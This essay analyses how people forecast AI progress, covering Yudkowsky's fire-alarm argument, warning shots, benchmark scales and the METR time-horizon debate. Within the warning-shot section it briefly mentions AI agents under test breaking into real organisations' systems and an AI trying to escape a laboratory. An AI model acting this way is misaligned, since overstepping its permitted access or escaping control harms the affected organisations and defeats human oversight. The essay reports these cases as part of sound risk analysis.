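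Other experiments found that logarithmic charts improve forecasts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), a study of 122 people, these charts brought predictions close to the correct value for growth of around 31%. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people, who extrapolated straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. A logarithmic scale helped. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) tested whether each scale misleads in different contexts, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed.

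The shape of the data probably explains part of the conflict. People are good at extending straight lines, which helps them with a logarithmic chart as long as the percentage growth is steady. But by mid-April 2020 the percentage growth in American deaths was falling, so anyone who extended the line straight would have overshot, as the group shown the logarithmic chart tended to do. A logarithmic chart should therefore be more useful early in a trend, when a linear chart looks flat, if someone explains how to read the logarithmic one.

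### What experts expected of AI

Experts understand exponential growth and can calculate it, but they can still underestimate a fast trend, as the solar forecasts showed. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and experienced forecasters, reported similar errors in forecasts about AI. The median expert forecast was that models would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems, but they reached 33%.

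That error is large in percentage points, but could be fairly small in time. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it often follows an S-curve. If the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubled every four months, a score would take a little over six months to go from 14% to 33%, so the experts might have predicted roughly the right curve, but with each score arriving half a year too late. Losing half a year is still serious for someone who needs 12 months to respond.

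The median expert also expected the best 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times out of five) to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May it had reached 3.1 hours. Because this is a record, it can't fall unless someone revises the measurements, so the forecast will be about right only if the horizon grows by less than 10% in the remaining seven months. Even if the horizon takes seven months to double, it will be over six hours by December.

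Two forecasts are too few to establish a general bias, and they don't prove that the experts misunderstood exponential growth. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or been reluctant to predict a number that sounded extreme. Either would be enough to make an expert's forecast a late warning.

Between 2025 and 2026, however, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pushed back their expected date for the arrival of general AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the forecasts that turned out too low, because someone can be surprised by how quickly models improve at programming tests and also decide that those tests have less to do with general intelligence than they had thought.

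A later forecast date can also sound more reassuring than it is. If the expected date of an event moves six months later over a year, the event is still six months closer at the end of that year than it was at the start.

### The fire alarm argument

Some people correctly expect a trend to become dangerous and still do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, offers an explanation in his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

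Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was an actual fire. People leave anyway because everyone has heard the alarm and knows that the others have too, so nobody will look foolish for going. With smoke alone, each person worries that the others don't see a danger. He thinks fear of embarrassment holds people back, rather than doubt about the fire.

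Yudkowsky then argues that no AI result will work like an alarm. Experts don't agree on any sign that AGI is close, and even the people who make a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away. They flew two years later. Anyone who waits until concern is respectable will therefore wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his conclusion that people who don't act without an alarm will start when "it's too late to help much, in the best case".

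The history of AI milestones gives his argument some support. The online FAQ *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. AI systems have since achieved them without convincing most people that AGI was close. The FAQ's example of a possible alarm was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but people did not generally agree on what it meant.

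People are sometimes right to dismiss a test once AI passes it, because the test turns out to measure less than they had thought. Chess computers, for example, turned out to be good at chess and little else, so people who refused to treat chess as an alarm were right. But if people dismiss every test that AI passes, no test can ever serve as a warning.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", advances that would show in time that human-level AI was coming. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that this only works if there is ample time between the canaries collapsing and AGI arriving. That interval has to be longer than the response time. If people haven't agreed beforehand which advances count as canaries, they will spend some of the interval arguing.

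Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that a fire alarm is the wrong model for how a society comes to take a risk seriously. People have acted on other slow-moving dangers, such as climate change, without a single event that made it clear to everyone that it was time to act. Many smaller things can make it less embarrassing to express concern, and their effects can add up.

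Events since then fit Grace's account fairly well. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No single result prompted it, but afterwards it was much harder to dismiss the concern as eccentric. Yudkowsky could reply that signing is easy and that the test is whether people act in time.

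### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's argument relies on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a small vent in the wall. If nobody had reported it after six minutes, they ended the experiment.

Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. When a student sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who had been told to ignore it, only one in ten did. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. If each person had behaved as people did when alone, the chance of at least one of the three reporting it would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³).

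The presence of other people did hold the students back, as Yudkowsky claims, but the reason is less clear. Those who hadn't reported the smoke told the researchers afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They had seen that the others were calm and concluded that there was probably no danger. By their own account, they hadn't believed there was a fire and kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

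Participants' explanations may be unreliable, since people don't always know or admit they were embarrassed. A better test would let participants see the others without being seen. This would remove the embarrassment, but the others' calm would still influence what participants believed.

For a gradual AI trend, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If people privately see the danger but fear ridicule, an anonymous survey could reveal how many others agree with them. If they take everyone else's calm as evidence, a survey might only confirm that most people are calm. They would need to understand that the others are also relying on everyone else's calm, and that nobody has independently checked.

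The experiment shows that groups can ignore smoke, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace, because Latané and Darley never sounded an alarm to see whether it would make people move. In three of the eight groups, someone reported the smoke without an alarm. This is consistent with Grace's view, although eight groups are too few to give a reliable rate. The setting was also very different from a public debate, because the students were strangers with six minutes to decide, whereas people who worry about AI have years to publish their arguments and find others who agree.

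For slow trends, the timing of the reports matters more than the averages. The smoke kept coming until it was thick enough to obscure the students' vision, yet of the 24 people in the groups of three, one reported it in the first four minutes and only two more did so later. Once people had settled on a harmless explanation, few changed their minds as the evidence got stronger.

### Can a warning shot do the alarm's work?

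If neither curves nor test results alarm people, an accident or near miss might. Such an event is a warning shot if it changes minds while there is still time to prevent something worse. The FAQ on fire alarms distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A gold medal in mathematics might be a fire alarm, because it would show what AI can do, while an AI trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot.

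A warning shot has some of the qualities Yudkowsky finds in an alarm. Everyone hears about it at about the same time, and nobody looks foolish for discussing it. People also don't have to extrapolate, which they do badly, because the harm has already happened.

This has worked in some cases. Around 1960 the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had never approved it for sale, but in 1962 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective. In 2015 South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. The government then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, which helped the country test for COVID-19 far sooner than most countries in early 2020.

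In both cases, the response also depended heavily on circumstances. A bill to reform American drug law had stalled before the thalidomide scandal, so Congress already had something to pass. And most countries where people had only read about MERS in the news didn't prepare as South Korea did, although they all had access to the information.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from an accident, or none. They can often blame one careless company or one faulty safeguard, fix that, and leave the underlying trend alone. Frequent small incidents may even reduce alarm, because people get used to them. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations. People could read these incidents either as proof of a growing danger or as a series of badly configured tests.

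A more basic problem is that an incident may come too late for people to respond. With the four-month doubling time of the earlier example, a response that takes 12 months has to start by the time the trend reaches one eighth of the danger threshold, or sooner if people first need time to agree on it. An incident at half the threshold leaves only four months to agree on a response and carry it out.

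If incidents cause more harm as the measured trend rises, an early incident may be too small to change many minds, and by the time a large enough one happens, it may be too late to act. Accidents vary a lot in severity, so an early one could be shocking by chance. But a government that plans to wait for such an accident before responding is relying on that chance, and on the harm falling on someone else.

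## Does the shape of an AI trend depend on the measuring scale?

People can watch charts of AI capability instead of waiting for an accident, but whether the line flattens, rises steadily or shoots upwards can depend on the unit on the vertical axis. A model that scores 60% on a test isn't twice as capable as one that scores 30%, in the way that 2,000 cases in an epidemic are twice as many as 1,000.

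### Why a percentage score has to flatten

No model can score above 100%, so if AI keeps improving, its scores on any fixed test must eventually level off, even if the improvement is speeding up. Scores can also stay flat at the bottom, because models can improve a great deal and still fail every question. The scores therefore follow an S-curve with a ceiling set by the test's maximum score.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, reached its ceiling in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. After that, the test could no longer register progress, even if later models were more capable.

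The two scores come from different sets of problems. The launch version had 50. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise may therefore come from the corrections. Without them, the curve might have flattened well below 100%, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Tests can also have a floor above zero, since guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

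How quickly scores approach a test's maximum depends on the difficulty of its questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of capability. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

Even between the floor and the ceiling, the shape depends on how someone expresses the score. Suppose four models, released a year apart, get 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same test:

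| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Right answers per wrong answer | Natural logarithm of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 19 | 2.9 |

The score is flattening, the ratio of right to wrong answers is growing almost exponentially, and the logarithm of that ratio is rising in nearly a straight line. All three describe the same answers, so the data can't show which is the "real" trend.

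### How the Epoch Capabilities Index spaces models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the logarithmic version. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model and D the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, α, is large if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The function σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%:

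σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 95% at three.

A program then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through the benchmarks they share with models in between.

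The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Less obviously, the choice of σ also sets the distances between models. Using the logistic curve means assuming that going from 73% to 88% takes as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. An S-curve that approaches 100% more slowly, such as the cumulative Cauchy distribution, would turn the four scores in the table into yearly gains of 0.9, 1.6 and 3.8 units, so progress that looked steady with the logistic curve would be accelerating.

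Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the scores don't show which curve is right. On a single test, progress across the same four models would appear to slow if we used the straight line.

The choice matters less when many tests overlap, because a model near the ceiling of one is often in the middle range of another. But the result still assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula makes those steps equal, but no independent measurement has confirmed that they are.

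### The same progress in points and in minutes

METR's time horizon expresses capability as a length of time. Ho and colleagues compared it with their own estimates and found that capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). In minutes, the relationship is:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies this to their estimates for four models, with o1 and GPT-5 at high reasoning settings. The times come from the formula and aren't METR's measurements.

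| AI model | Capability, C | Rise in C | Time horizon | Rise in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 0.21 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.28 | 0.47 | 46 minutes | 38 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The last rise in capability is smaller than the one before it, but measured in minutes it is more than three times as large. A reader could conclude that progress slowed in 2025 or that it took off, depending on which column they read. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the published index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, each 10-point step, such as 130 to 140 or 140 to 150, about quadruples the horizon.

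The exponential shape doesn't come from METR's choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, suggested that it might, because its author could recover the trend from models' overall accuracy alone. A METR staff member replied in the comments that other curves give an exponential too. They attributed this to the lengths of METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and to models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate. If every few extra percentage points bring in tasks twice as long, a steady rise in the score means that the length of task models can complete doubles at regular intervals.

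The post also pointed out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025. One or two extra successes on those tasks could change a model's horizon considerably.

### Lewis's argument about the vertical axis

In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that there is no good scale for plotting AI capability. Saying that capability is accelerating or flattening requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same increase. Celsius is such a scale for temperature. In his view AI has none, so terms like "exponential" and "hitting a wall" partly reflect the choice of scale.

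He divides the problem into two steps. First, a test score has to measure some trait, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. Second, that trait has to correspond to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. If either step exaggerates some differences and shrinks others, the size of a gain in score loses its meaning. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has probably learnt more than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better at mathematics.

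Lewis concedes that another choice of σ would leave the overall trend in the ECI much the same. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. Benchmarks released since 2024 have, on average, about 1.5 times the slope of older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that recent models are trained for. He thinks this could have produced some of the acceleration that the ECI shows in 2024.

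METR's measure shows an acceleration at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR's task suite joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones, and the trend in scores bends near the join. Both measures could therefore have the same distortion, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. WeirdML, a benchmark that stayed the same throughout, showed no acceleration, as he would expect, but a single benchmark is weak evidence.

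Lewis also objects to reading time horizons as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in minutes. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired.

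The relative size of GPT advances can depend heavily on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a little less than twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although their data on GPT-3 are sparse. Lewis puts the later step at about 30 times as large as the earlier one when both are measured in minutes of time horizon. Many users were less impressed by the later step than by the earlier one.

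This criticism doesn't rule out an exponential trend in METR's time horizons. A minute means the same thing at every point on METR's chart, and an employer who pays by the hour has reason to care how long a task an AI can finish. Anyone can check whether the time horizon on METR's tasks doubles every few months, but nobody has the unit needed to check whether AI capability does. Showing that AI capability is levelling off would require the same unit, so Lewis's argument is no more a reason for calm than for alarm.

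Researchers may still find better units. Lewis notes that early thermometers disagreed too, because mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, and that physicists took a long time to develop a true temperature scale. For now, he considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's progress. But these figures may change only after a capability has spread, which would make them less useful for early warning.

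### Are all tenfold gains equally hard?

On METR's usual chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much height as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether the two rises are comparable. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If p is the chance of success and t the time a person needs, the version that Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline is:

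log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here a is the AI's ability, and b is the effect of each doubling of t, which is the same for all systems. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with f(log₂(t)), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls as t rises. They built f as a spline, a curve made of short pieces joined together, and fitted its shape to the data.

They also fitted a second model using item-response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The model gives each task its own difficulty, so two ten-minute tasks can differ. It also accounts for how often repeated attempts at a task have the same result. An AI's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

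Both new models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the baseline did, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For any single system, the difference was usually too small to be sure of, and for the strongest systems the old and new fits are nearly the same.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes are therefore hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

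Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the estimated horizons have grown exponentially. The fits don't use release dates, so the growth over time can't be built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates, a, match METR's published horizons almost exactly once rescaled (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's chart may be a good record of ability on its tasks but give the wrong number of minutes for some points.

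Nobody knows how f continues beyond the longest tasks, which take people up to about 30 hours. If f has another flat stretch there, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from days to weeks. If f is steep there, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising, and observers might mistake the stall for the top of an S-curve.

These results depend on METR's tasks and timings. METR had no valid measurement of the human time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real software work, which other critics question.

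### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether AI acquires some abilities in jumps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't have predicted it. They listed 137 such abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Part of the jump from 8% to 80% reflects a gap in the data, since the third model was 13 times the size of the second.

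*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the jumps in language models' abilities to the way researchers had scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the share of fully correct answers goes from almost zero to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%. Giving partial credit for each correct digit would show steady improvement instead of a late jump.

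Berti and colleagues think this explanation goes too far. Partial credit can reward badly wrong answers. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. On some tasks, including translation from French to English, Wei and colleagues had found jumps even with partial credit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) also describes an information retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all unless it has a minimum number of layers.

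Later work described in the survey supports parts of both positions. Du and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two knowledge tests with smoother scores. Sun and Wang (2025) examined more than 5,000 models and found gradual changes on all 12 benchmarks. But an average over so many different models could hide a jump within any one model family.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learnt the task and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but each run looked like either a jump or a failure. This could reconcile the two sides if it also holds for the largest models, which developers can't afford to train hundreds of times.

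Partial credit can give early warning by revealing progress while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. But many real tasks are worth nothing until every step works. On those tasks people will experience a sudden rise, which could still be harmful even if it is described as an effect of scoring.

### Order and dates

Models keep the same order on a test when someone changes the scale, for example by taking logarithms or using a different unit. But the order depends on the test. Claude models do better than the ECI predicts on a coding benchmark and worse than it predicts on one that uses images, while Ho and colleagues found Google's Gemini models stronger on the image benchmark. An overall ranking of closely matched models therefore depends on the mix of tests.

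A ranking of models also doesn't show how fast they are improving. Lewis points out that a company could release one large improvement as a single model or split it across a hundred, and the number of places climbed would differ a hundredfold.

The date on which an AI first does a particular task also stays the same when the scale changes, and it does contain information about time. In the earlier example, the measure crosses the danger threshold after 16 months on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, so the latest date for starting a response is also the same.

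Such a date is useful only if people fix the conditions beforehand, including the tools, the number of attempts and how reliably the AI must succeed. An AI may succeed once in a hundred attempts long before it succeeds 99 times in a hundred. The forecast date also depends on the scale, because a straight line drawn through percentage scores reaches a given level at a different time from one drawn through their logarithms.

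## Has AI progress passed its turning point?

Researchers have disagreed about the shape and timing of one AI trend, METR's time horizon. METR describes its growth as exponential. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania replied that an S-curve fits the same measurements and that its turning point had already passed. Models released over the following months tested both descriptions.

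### An exponential and an S-curve through the same data

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and a straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. They extended the line and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

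METR also tried a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted much worse. An appendix to the paper considers an S-curve. According to the Pennsylvania researchers, METR set it aside because the fitted turning point lay far in the future. On its website, METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and when only the left side of such a curve is fitted, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is the problem that Sandberg and colleagues describe, and it means the data can't show whether the ceiling is near or far.

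In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted their own S-curve to the measured horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve has its turning point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons) is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

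The evidence of a slowdown, and so the S-curve's apparently clear win, rests on only three of the 15 models: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They are the only ones released after 6 June 2025, and they came out within about five months. That date is also close to the end of the data, where fitted S-curves tend to put the turning point anyway.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The 27 and the 340 come from errors in raw time, which depend almost entirely on the latest models. The table shows how much each model would add to the total error if a curve put every model's horizon at half its measured value. The first three horizons are METR's, as rounded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last is METR's figure on the tasks it used in 2025.

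| AI model | Time horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 4 | 0.48 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 400 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4,700 | 0.48 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the same proportional mistake adds about 75,000 times as much to the squared error for GPT-5 as for GPT-3.5. A curve that gave GPT-4 no ability at all would add only about 1 to the mean squared error of 15 models, while one that missed GPT-5 by a tenth would add more than 12. An S-curve fitted in minutes can therefore miss the first five years of data with little effect on its total error, and its three adjustable numbers can be set to follow the last few models closely.

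METR fitted its line to minimise errors in logarithms, where every model counts equally, but Ge and colleagues scored it on errors in minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. A fair comparison would fit both curves by the same rule.

A good reason to prefer logarithms here is that the uncertainty in METR's measurements grows with the horizon. It runs to hours for recent models but can only be minutes for GPT-4, so a fit in raw time gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. But a fit in logarithms gives GPT-2 as much influence as GPT-5, although a model from 2019 provides no evidence of whether growth slowed in 2025.

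The S-curve also implies a ceiling, so it can be checked against later models. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 models means no single error can exceed about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore at most 157 minutes on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, two months after the supposed turn. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be below 314 minutes, or about five and a quarter hours.

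### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues don't rely on that single curve. They also propose a model with a mechanism, in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what an AI model can do without reasoning step by step, and "reasoning" is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The two constants, γ₁ and γ₂, set the scale. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

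In this account, base ability grew exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then levelled off as further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning then became the main source of growth, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The preprint appeared four months before the second date.

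The two-part model has a mean squared error of 204. When Ge and colleagues replaced both S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, and with flexible splines it was 512. These three errors are easier to compare with one another than with METR's 340, because Ge and colleagues fitted all three versions the same way, to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. But they still scored all three in raw minutes, so the latest AI models again dominate the error.

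The paper also contains a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially before the first turning point, grows at a falling percentage rate between the first and the last, and then levels off. With two curves that each start at growth rate k, the product grows at about 2k, then k, then not at all. Anyone who looked only at the early part would see an ordinary exponential.

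In the theorem, percentage growth never increases. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows it to rise before it falls, because of the "1 +" inside the brackets. While the reasoning term is small, the bracket stays near 1 and adds almost no growth. Once the reasoning term starts growing quickly, it adds its own growth to whatever remains of the base model's.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. They tested each curve on the same 15 AI models they had fitted it to, and their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's line. Nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply, and many other things changed between GPT-2 and GPT-5. They also write that the plateau is "baked into" the model, which includes no third technology to follow reasoning. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough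 of that size will come.

In the body of the paper, Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either alternative. In the conclusion, they say that the increase is not exponential but "plateauing or possibly linear". Their evidence supports what they say in the body but not this stronger claim.

### What the models of 2026 showed

METR changed how it measures time horizons twice in early 2026, which complicates any comparison with the earlier data. In January it moved to a new version of its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. On the new suite, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

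The first result that was hard to reconcile with the S-curve came before either change. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is close to the highest ceiling the curve allows, only a few months after the supposed turning point. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

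Comparing these later results with the S-curve requires raising its ceiling by roughly the same proportion as GPT-5's horizon rose, to just under 7 hours. Opus 4.6 alone doesn't refute that ceiling because, as Lee points out, METR's 95% interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence against it. Its horizon is more than twice the ceiling, so the single S-curve can be right only if METR's measurement was badly wrong.

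The two-part model is harder to judge because, as Ge and colleagues found, its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. If GPT-5's 3-hour horizon in August 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six and a half hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's measured horizon was more than twice as long, so both the two-part model and METR's original exponential were too low that spring.

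This leaves the main claim of the two-part model untested, because the model predicted a plateau only after July. Someone could also refit the model to the new data and get a higher ceiling and a later turning point. The COVID-19 forecasters did the same each time cases exceeded their predictions, and that didn't necessarily make their later forecasts wrong. But a model that can fit any result by moving its turning point isn't much use for deciding how much time is left.

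In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people read far too much into the Mythos result. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also thinks much of the recent gain comes from tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters, rather than from larger models. These are good reasons not to equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of an engineer's work. They are weaker as evidence of a slowdown, because Marcus himself notes that the chart for 80% success has the same general shape. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes on the old suite, and by May 2026 the best model had reached 3.1 hours on the new one.

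Mythos Preview could still be an outlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warns that it is a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. In that case, the next few models would fall back towards the earlier trend, which would look like the start of a plateau on a chart.

### Four trends that fit equally well

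Even if the S-curve of 2025 was wrong, the exponential may not be right. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item-response theory and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. But it keeps METR's assumption that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so a steady rise in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

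The four trends predict left-out data about equally well, but they give different dates for when an AI will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, or one that takes 125 years. The post connects the 125-year level with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated programming. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| Trend in ability | Growth of the time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
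|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

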